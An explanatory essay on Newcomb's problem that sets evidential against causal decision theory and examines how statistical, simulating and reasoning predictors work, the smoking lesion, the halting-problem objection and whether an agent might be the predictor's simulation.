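# How to decide when a predictor has forecast or simulated you, and what follows for precommitment

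## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the agent bets on something like the weather or a roulette wheel, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. Other cases involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The best known is Newcomb's problem, and much of what philosophers have written about predictors starts from it.

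The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know which choice it forecast.

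| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published the first analysis in 1969, in an essay called "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* then introduced it to a wider public. Nozick favored taking both boxes, while Newcomb, according to his collaborator Benford (2010), said he would take just the one, asking "why fight a God-like being?"

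*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states conditions that most writers leave implicit. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and nothing can alter the contents during that time. The agent plays once, cares only about the money, and values each extra dollar equally. The predictor's accuracy R, the probability that its forecast is correct given the agent's actual choice, is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Finally, the agent knows nothing about itself that suggests the predictor is more or less accurate for it than for other people. Without this condition, the agent could not use the predictor's general track record in its own calculation.

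### Expected value and the two formulas

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and $20 if tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $20 = $60. When the payoffs aren't money, decision theorists use utilities, which are numbers that measure how much the agent wants each outcome.

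The coin's probabilities stay the same whatever the agent does, but often an act changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, because she also had fun. Failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. It would plainly be a mistake to skip studying on the grounds that this is better whether she passes or fails, because studying raises her chance of passing, say from 20% to 90%. Using the probabilities that go with each act, the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

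So the probability of a state has to depend on the act in some way. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability: choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. In symbols, with A for an act and S for each possible state of the world,

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, and U is the utility of the resulting outcome. The formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory of rational decision, which Armendt sets out in much the same form.

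Causal decision theory (CDT) directs the agent to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. In the version David Lewis published in 1981, the states describe only what the agent cannot now influence, including how outcomes depend on its acts. Their probabilities then stay the same across acts:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

In the exam example, suppose the student is 20% sure she will pass either way, 70% sure she will pass only if she studies, and 10% sure she will fail either way. She cannot change tonight which of these is true. Weighting the outcomes by these probabilities gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same figures that the conditional probabilities gave. The two theories agree when an act is evidence for a state only because it helps to bring that state about.

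In Newcomb's problem they come apart. Given one-boxing, the probability that the million is in the box is R. Given two-boxing it is 1 − R. EDT therefore assigns

- one-boxing: 1,000,000R
- two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000R exceeds 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

| Accuracy R | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes |
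|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

The break-even point is so low because the opaque prize is a thousand times the visible one. Neal notes that it rises to 0.55 when the ratio is only ten to one. If the predictor is not equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. For example, if the predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers but only 5% of one-boxers, the expected payoff is $50,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

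For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. The choice cannot move it, so p appears in both lines:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher whatever p is, and R drops out of the comparison. R can still affect how much the agent expects to get. Someone who is sure of being a two-boxer and faces a 90% accurate predictor should set p near 0.1 and expect about $101,000. Under CDT, that person would expect about $100,000 from taking only the opaque box, so taking both is still right.

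*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the contrast in statistical terms. In EDT, an act's value is the average payoff among agents who in fact choose it. In CDT, it is the average payoff if an outside intervention set the act and left everything upstream of it unchanged. A statistician would call the first a correlation and the second a causal effect.

### Where the two arguments part

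The case for two-boxing is usually put as a dominance argument. One act dominates another when it does better in every state.

1. The opaque box already holds the million or already holds nothing, and the agent's choice has no causal influence on which.
2. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $0.
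4. When one act pays more than another in every state, and the choice has no causal influence on the state, the agent should choose the act that pays more.
5. So the agent should take both boxes.

The case for one-boxing is an expected-value argument.

1. Given one-boxing, the million is in the box with probability R. Given two-boxing, it is there with probability 1 − R.
2. The value of an act is the average of its payoffs, with each state weighted by its probability given the act.
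3. With R above 0.5005, one-boxing has the higher value.
4. The agent should choose the act with the highest value.
5. So the agent should take only the opaque box.

Both camps can accept the description of the boxes, the payoffs, the predictor's record and the goal of maximizing expected value. They disagree about premise 2 of the expected-value argument, which raises the question of whether the probability of a state may depend on an act that does not cause it. Anyone who says it may must reject premise 4 of the dominance argument, and anyone who says it may not must reject the weights that favor one-boxing.

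Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* answered yes. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's reply to them. These readers argued that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which is the lesson of the exam. They could also point out that dominance depends on how the states are defined. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. A causal decision theorist can reply to this second point that, once the forecast is made, the agent's choice influences whether it turns out right, so those states fail the test in premise 4.

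Nozick had considered the readers' rule himself and given it up because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in early middle age and also produces a leaning toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whichever father he had, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball in order to make survival more likely, since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. The probabilities of the states depend on the man's act, yet dominance still seems the right guide.

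Nozick conceded in a note to the 1969 essay that the example is less clear-cut than it looks. The man's preference for academic life is already evidence about the gene, so once he has noticed it, his choice may give him no further evidence. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is still evidence about the prediction, by stipulation. He also warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by finding a similar easy one, because whatever makes the first case hard may be a reason to decide it differently.

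*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a more direct argument for premise 4. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which option would pay better. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent knows this in advance, so there is no reason to wait for the signal before acting on it. A one-boxer can reply that the agent's choice is still evidence about the contents for the agent, who has not seen them, though not for the friend, who has. But it is uncomfortable to turn down advice that one knows a better-informed well-wisher would give. This seems to me the strongest argument two-boxers have, and it does not rely on exotic genes.

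*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "But it is uncomfortable to turn down advice that one knows a better-informed well-wisher would give."*

Causal decision theorists describe the disagreement as one between good news and good choices. Learning that you have one-boxed would be excellent news, because it would mean the million is probably there. Jeffrey saw no such gap. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes him as saying that an agent deciding between two acts "makes the news". EDT also has the advantage of needing only conditional probabilities, which are far better understood than causes.

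Raising the predictor's accuracy does not settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* maintains that a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes even if the predictor was certain to be right. Lower accuracy is awkward for EDT. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, though EDT still favors one-boxing by $199,000. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people, but anyone who one-boxes at high accuracy and takes both boxes at 0.6 has some reason for one-boxing other than EDT's formula.

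### Acts, policies, dispositions and precommitments

Both formulas evaluate an act, which is a single choice on one occasion, such as pressing the snooze button this morning. Several later arguments instead evaluate policies, dispositions or precommitments. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, for example getting up at seven if it is a workday and sleeping in if it is not. A disposition is a standing tendency to act a certain way in a given kind of situation, such as reaching for the snooze button whenever an alarm rings. Precommitment is an earlier step that fixes or constrains a later choice, such as leaving the alarm clock across the room the night before.

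These differences already divided Gardner's readers. Some wrote that if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try hard to settle on one box so that the predictor would detect this. If the forecast came first, they would take both. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational.

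### How people divide

Nozick wrote in 1969 that people "seem to divide almost evenly" on the problem and that many on each side think the other side silly. Philosophers remain split. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. On Newcomb's problem, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39.03% accepting or leaning toward two boxes, 31.19% toward one, and 30.81% giving some other answer. (The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) These percentages cover 1,071 people; the other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Two-boxing was much more popular among the 48 decision theorists who answered, with 73% favoring two boxes and 21% favoring one.

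Non-philosophers have usually favored one-boxing. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favored one box and 37 favored both, with the rest proposing to cheat or rejecting the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews later experiments, in which 17 of 19 participants one-boxed in 1979 and 65% of 40 did so in 1992, and adds two new studies. In the first, a majority again took one box. The second took more care to rule out the idea that the choice affects the earlier forecast, and most of its participants took both boxes. The paper attributes the reversal to that change. If this is right, many lay one-boxers never accepted premise 1 of the dominance argument, and they chose one box more because of a belief about how the predictor works than because of a view about which probabilities a rational agent should use.

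## How a predictor can work, and what its accuracy depends on

Newcomb's problem specifies how often the predictor is right, but not how it makes its forecasts. There are three broad ways to make them. The predictor could use statistics on how people who resemble the agent have chosen. It could run a simulation, a working copy of the agent that faces a copy of the choice. Or it could reason about the agent's decision procedure without running it. A decision procedure is the rule or computation that turns the agent's beliefs and values into a choice, and a predictor could work out its result in the same way that you can tell the product of two large even numbers is even without multiplying them.

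A prediction matches the agent's choice for a different reason under each method. Statistical predictions come true because background factors, such as education, influence both the agent and the people in the data. A simulation matches the agent because the same process runs twice. A predictor that reasons about the agent's decision procedure is right because it derives what the procedure must output, and the agent then carries the procedure out. The agent's choice never causes the prediction, but the method affects what the agent can find out about the forecast before choosing and which agents the predictor gets wrong.

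### What "95% accurate" can mean

Suppose that 95% of people take both boxes, and a predictor always forecasts two-boxing. Its hit rate, the share of its forecasts that come true, is 95%, but it is wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing pays nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000, and even EDT recommends taking both. A predictor that is right about 95% of one-boxers and 95% of two-boxers has the same hit rate, but with this predictor EDT strongly favors one-boxing.

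The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this issue in 1975. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to describe the hit rate, and concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate answer. Neal instead stipulates the conditional accuracy R, which measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. Robert Stalnaker has recalled that he first saw no puzzle in a 90% accurate predictor, because he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could forecast this for everybody. He was wrong about how people choose, but if he had been right, such a predictor would have had a high hit rate and no skill.

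The share of one-box forecasts that come true can also differ from the predictor's accuracy. If 5% of people one-box and the predictor is 95% accurate about both groups, it correctly forecasts one-boxing for 4.75% of people and wrongly forecasts it for another 4.75%, so only half of its one-box forecasts come true. This share doesn't matter for EDT, which uses the probability of the million given the act, not the probability of the act given the forecast.

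### Statistics about people like the agent

Fairly crude statistics can predict people's choices better than chance. Stanton's *The Aaronson Oracle* describes a machine that Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the early 1950s to play matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. The machine looked for patterns in its opponent's recent moves, and its lifetime score against human players was 5,010 to 3,507. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a program that guesses which of two keys a person will press next. It was right about 70% of the time. Aaronson could not beat it even though he knew how it worked, but one student held it to 50%.

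Nobody has run a Newcomb problem with a real predictor of this sort, but in a 1992 study the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky pretended to. They told participants that a program developed at MIT had forecast their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed, but they later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

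Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could build a genuine statistical predictor today. It could sort people into 16 categories using four ordinary attributes, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimeters. The builder then has to learn how often people in each category one-box. Asking them isn't enough, because people may act differently when the money is real. Instead, the builder tells a sample of people that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, perhaps bribing others to vouch for this, and records what they do. If the data don't allow predictions that accurate, the builder tells a new sample a lower figure, and repeats this until the predictor can achieve the stated accuracy.

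Neal works through an example with two categories:

| Category | Share of all people | Share of the category who one-box | How often the predictor forecasts one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| B | 20% | 55% | 100% |

The obvious rule is to forecast two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B. One-boxers are 15% of the population (4% in A and 11% in B), so this rule correctly forecasts 11/15, or 73%, of them, and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the people in A. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing, so EDT and CDT conflict even though the predictor uses only each person's group and a random draw.

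This only works if the agent doesn't know too much. Neal discusses a story by Viger and colleagues in which a predictor called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so both theories recommend taking both boxes.

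If agents don't know their own category, the 77% figure still applies to them. It can also be roughly right for agents who know their category but have no idea how people in it tend to choose, because their own choice is then evidence about those people. Neal calculated how accurate such an agent should expect a predictor to be if it has two categories and is 70% accurate overall. When the categories are equal in size, the answer is exactly 70%. When they contain 80% and 20% of the population, it is about 72% for someone in the larger category and 63% for someone in the smaller one, still far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

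Private knowledge is harder to deal with, because an agent who thinks of an unusual argument while deliberating may doubt that the people in the predictor's data thought of it too. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret or make them very narrow, but concedes that it is an empirical question whether this would satisfy real participants.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defense

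Neal thinks the agent should take both boxes against this predictor. His argument starts from a well-known case that has no predictor but has the same structure as Nozick's gene example. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are strongly correlated, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer. CDT recommends smoking, and almost everyone agrees. But smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news.

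Defenders of EDT usually answer with the tickle defense, that Susan can already feel the craving through which the lesion works. Nozick conceded the same point about his own example. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of those without it. Suppose also that 80% of people with the craving smoke and 10% of people without it do, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 81% of smokers have the lesion, but only about 25% of nonsmokers do. Among people with the craving, however, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. Once Susan notices her craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT recommends that she smoke.

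The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, also concludes that the two theories agree about what Susan should do if she can feel the tickle, so the case can't show that either is wrong.

The same defense could make EDT recommend two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem. If a predictor relies only on the agent's initial inclination, and the agent is aware of that inclination, the final choice provides no further evidence about the boxes. The defense fails only if the common cause affects something the agent can't observe before choosing. Neal suggests the agent's decision rule. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts about the lesion, and the lesion makes people more likely to reason as CDT recommends, and so to smoke. Susan's desire to smoke is then no evidence that she has the lesion, and she learns which rule she follows by reaching a decision.

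Ahmed dismissed this version, as did Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defense in the early 1980s. Ahmed argued that a lesion that causes smoking would also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion must work through something other than the decision rule. Eells argued that a common cause can change a rational person's beliefs and desires, but not their decision rule. Neal replies to Ahmed that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation, and to Eells that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people do make mistakes about decision rules.

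Neal's replies show that the case is possible. Ahmed is also in a weak position to deny this, because he argues similarly about two prisoners who reason alike. He says that knowing your desires and inclinations is not enough if what you share with the other prisoner is a process of deliberation, since you only find out where that process leads by deciding. But a defender of EDT can accept that the case is possible and say that Susan should not smoke in it. Intuitions about the original lesion case don't settle whether she should smoke in this one, because they may depend on her being able to feel the craving.

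A predictor can also create a correlation that self-knowledge does not remove. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a trading program that will lose $150 million if a company it has invested in has a scandal. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly asks it for $100 million. The researcher sends this request only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program won't pay. Given the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends paying, even though the payment can't prevent a scandal. The correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending the request, so the program can't remove it by noticing a craving or other motive in itself.

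### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal next considers a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. The predictor has estimated what share of a population would one-box. If this share is above one half, it puts the million in every participant's box. Otherwise, it leaves every box empty. Participants know only that the share is either R or 1 − R.

Take R = 0.8. Before choosing, a participant who knows nothing else considers it equally likely that 80% or 20% of people one-box. If she sees herself as typical, then by Bayes' rule, taking one box should raise her probability that the share is 80% to

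(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So one-boxing makes her 80% confident that the box is full, and two-boxing makes her 80% confident that it is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000, the same as with an individual predictor of the same accuracy. But in any given population, every box has the same contents, and each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. Neal concludes from this that one-boxing is a mistake.

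This brings out the causal intuition well, but defenders of EDT can reply that if populations of both kinds are equally common, most one-boxers live where the boxes are full and most two-boxers live where they are empty. Across all the populations, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000. Neal compares people within a population, while EDT compares people across populations. The participant doesn't know which kind of population she is in, but her choice can't change it, so the original dispute about which probabilities to use remains.

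Neal then returns to the category predictor. In a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else, the predictor might use church records, library loans or bowling scores. You don't know which of these differences have shaped your own thinking. Neal argues that if you knew every causal link between your choice and the forecast, you would clearly take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the links are, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know them. Ahmed rejects this inference. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box before you learn the links but not afterwards, so he thinks different acts can be rational at the two times. The inference also matters for whether an agent should pay to learn the common cause. Neal shows that EDT and CDT can recommend different choices even when the predictor has no strange powers,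 but his case for two-boxing is unlikely to persuade someone who accepts Ahmed's reply.

### Running a copy of the agent

Sorting people into categories gives a predictor only limited accuracy, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal thinks that for near-perfect accuracy across all kinds of people, the predictor would have to scan each participant's brain and simulate both the thoughts that follow and the room the participant is in. He had already taken this view in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

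If a predictor simulates you well, you lose the usual reason to think you are an exception to its predictions. When you think of a new argument for taking both boxes, a statistical predictor may have no data on people who thought of it, but your simulated copy will think of it too. If the copy is faithful enough, you may also be unsure whether you are the simulation.

It may not be possible to simulate people this well. Under classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule and calculate what happens next. But under quantum mechanics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly (the no-cloning theorem). It is not known whether a person's choices depend on details that fine. Neal suspects that a scan could produce a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that for some people this being would still have a significant chance of choosing differently.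 Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, regards the predictability of human brains as an unsolved scientific question.

Computer programs are different because digital computers are designed to let people copy their contents exactly. Neal notes that if the agent is a program in an artificial environment, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and get a perfect forecast before the original starts to deliberate. He adds that this is no longer the standard problem, and that the right choice for such an agent might not be right for a person.

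### Reasoning about the procedure

A predictor doesn't always need to simulate an agent to know what it will do. If the predictor knows that the agent understands the payoffs and follows CDT without error, it can conclude from the dominance argument that the agent will take both boxes. It could forecast a committed follower of either theory from a short description. So Neal's claim that very high accuracy requires simulation is most plausible for people whose reasoning is unsettled.

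Soares and Fallenstein describe the link between a prediction and the choice it predicts as logical. Two identical deterministic programs can't give different answers to the same question, even if neither has any causal effect on the other. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the same kind of constraint arises whenever others know something about an agent's procedure and act on what they expect it to do. That knowledge can be imperfect, as in one of their examples, where programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings predict its choice with 90% accuracy. The errors could come from an incomplete description of the agent's procedure, a mistake in reasoning about it, or the agent's failure to follow it.

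### Agents that are hard to predict

An agent can limit a predictor's accuracy, however good the predictor is, most simply by randomizing. If the agent decides by a fair coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, no forecast can have more than a 50% chance of being right. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.8, the limit is 80%. Randomizing only works if the process is really unpredictable. You could decide to one-box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Your choice would feel random until you did the sum, but a good simulation would predict it by doing the same sum.

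Nozick dealt with randomizers by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for them, which Neal finds unmotivated. Without such a rule, randomizing can make a person's choice independent of the forecast. Suppose half of participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell perfectly which group each person is in. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so its forecasts are correct for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But someone who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the million is there, whichever choice the randomizing produces.

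The predictor could randomize as well. Aaronson points out in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that it only needs to know the probabilities of the agent's choices. It could fill the box with probability p for an agent who one-boxes with probability p. The agent's expected payoff is then 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. EDT again favors one-boxing and CDT two-boxing, although the predictor's accuracy drops to 50% when p is one half.

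A predictor's accuracy can also depend on whether the agent learns the forecast. If a contrary agent takes both boxes when told it will take one, and one box when told it will take both, no announced forecast can come true. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude in *Embedded Agency* that with such an agent, a predictor is either inaccurate or does not reveal its forecast. If an agent always does as predicted, either forecast would come true, so the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. The predictor has this power because of how the agent responds to forecasts. If an agent one-boxes whatever it hears, only the one-box forecast can come true.

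A prediction can still be accurate if it stays secret. Aaronson suggests that a predictor could put its forecast in a sealed envelope and let the agent open it after choosing. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box likewise hides the prediction until the agent has chosen.

Secrecy fails if the agent can compute the forecast for itself. This is the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which goes back to a post called *Example decision theory problem*. The agent is a program with much more computing power than the predictor, and it knows how the predictor works. The two can't each run a complete simulation of the other, since neither run would ever finish. So the weaker predictor has to reason about the agent, while the agent can run the predictor:

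1. The agent computes the forecast, so it knows what is in the opaque box.
2. Whatever the box holds, taking both now pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 and 2.
4. It therefore forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent that lacks the computing power to work out the forecast, and one-boxes for simple reasons, gets the million. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* therefore describes the case as one where more computing power appears to hurt. The extra power makes no difference to a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes anyway. It hurts a follower of EDT, who would one-box if the box's contents were unknown but has no reason to once the computation has revealed them. It would not hurt an agent that settled on one-boxing by reasoning simple enough for the predictor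 to follow, and then stuck to it whatever it computed.

### The halting problem objection

Some people object that computer science rules out accurate predictors. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) applies this result to choice and concludes that, in general, no algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. If a program P could predict any agent from a description of it, one could write an agent that runs P on its own description and does the opposite of what P predicts. P would either get this agent wrong or never produce an answer.

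The proof is sound, but it shows only that no program can predict every possible agent. Newcomb's problem requires a predictor that is usually right about the agents it meets. A predictor that fails on the contrary program, and on a few others like it, can still be right about 99% of the people it meets. A predictor that works from church records and library loans doesn't need to compute anyone's reasoning.

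The objection also leaves out time limits. An agent that has to choose within an hour computes for at most an hour, so a predictor with a faster machine and a full description of the agent can simulate it to the end. The contrary agent must run P before it can defy the forecast, which it can't do if running P would take it more than an hour. Aaronson notes that the predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent. For example, a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the input. The objection regains some force if the agent has more computing power than the predictor, because the agent may then be able to compute the forecast and defy it. Aaronson thinks the more serious obstacle is physical, since a predictor may never be able to gather enough information about a person without destroying what it is trying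 to measure.

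## When you might be the simulation

CDT recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has already filled the opaque box before the agent chooses. But if the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the agent, the agent may have reason to doubt that the box has been filled yet. The copy also believes it is in front of two boxes, and it chooses before the predictor fills the real one. An agent who might be the copy can one-box to cause the million to be there, which is the kind of reason CDT accepts.

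### The argument

1. The predictor forecasts your choice by running a simulation of you, and the simulation has experiences like yours.
2. Nothing you can observe or remember tells you whether you are the original or the simulation, so you should consider each equally likely.
3. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or to leave it empty.
4. Whichever you are, you want the original to receive as much money as possible.
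5. So CDT recommends taking one box.

If you are the simulation, one-boxing gains the original $1,000,000. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Neal sets out the four situations you could be in. The table shows what the original receives in each.

| Your choice | You are the original; the simulation took one box | You are the original; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the original will take one box | You are the simulation; the original will take both |
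|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, and taking one is better by $1,000,000 in the last two. Neither act dominates, so you have to weigh these gains by how likely you are to be the original or the simulation. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever your credence (degree of belief) that you are the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the opaque prize were only ten times the visible one, the threshold would be 1 in 11, or about 9%.

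EDT also recommends one-boxing here. Neal calculates that the gain from one-boxing under EDT is $999,000 × R, nearly twice the CDT figure when the predictor is nearly perfect. The EDT figure is higher because EDT also counts your one-boxing as evidence that the other version of you one-boxes. When R is 0.5, your choice is no evidence about the other version's choice, and the gain is $499,500 under both theories.

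The argument does not change CDT. It rejects premise 1 of the dominance argument, that your choice has no influence on what is in the box. It also weakens the appeal to a friend who can see inside the box. As *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out, if you are the simulation, your friend may not really be there. A friend who is there and understands the situation will tell you to take one box.

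Several people came up with this idea independently. Neal wrote a paper on it in the 1980s, which the journal *Mind* rejected, and returned to the idea in 2006. Aaronson thought of it around 2002 and published it on his blog in November 2005. The philosopher David Lewis came close in 1979, when he wrote that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation" and imagined a replica of himself deciding whether to take his thousand. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such replicas without asking how you would know you aren't one.

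It is debatable whether this is still Newcomb's problem, since the agent normally knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal thinks that if we insist on this condition, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal argues that if only simulation can be that accurate, CDT also recommends one-boxing in those cases, so the appeal of one-boxing is no evidence for EDT over CDT. This argument doesn't extend to agents whose choices a predictor can work out without simulating them.

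### How likely you are to be the copy

Splitting your credence evenly between being the original and being the simulation is natural when the predictor always runs exactly one simulation. It is less clear what to believe when the predictor only sometimes runs one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which a predictor with 75% accuracy is modelled with a coin flip. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability one half. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The forecast is right half the time on heads and always on tails, which averages to 75%.

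One-boxing is the better plan when judged beforehand (ex ante), with an expected payoff of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing. But an agent already in front of the boxes could be in any of three positions: the original after heads, the original after tails, or the simulation after tails. To apply CDT, the agent needs a belief about which position it is in (a self-locating belief).

Philosophers have argued about such beliefs mostly through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga presented in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, not knowing what day it is, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say one half, because she already knew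 she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking. Thirders say one third, because if the experiment were run many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

The 75% predictor has the same structure. You face the boxes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

| Position | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Original, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
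| Original, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulation, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfers assign heads and tails a probability of one half each, then split the tails half equally between the original and the simulation. Thirders start from the average number of versions of you in each of the three positions, which is one half for each, so each position gets a probability of one third. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 for a halfer, and 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, for a thirder.

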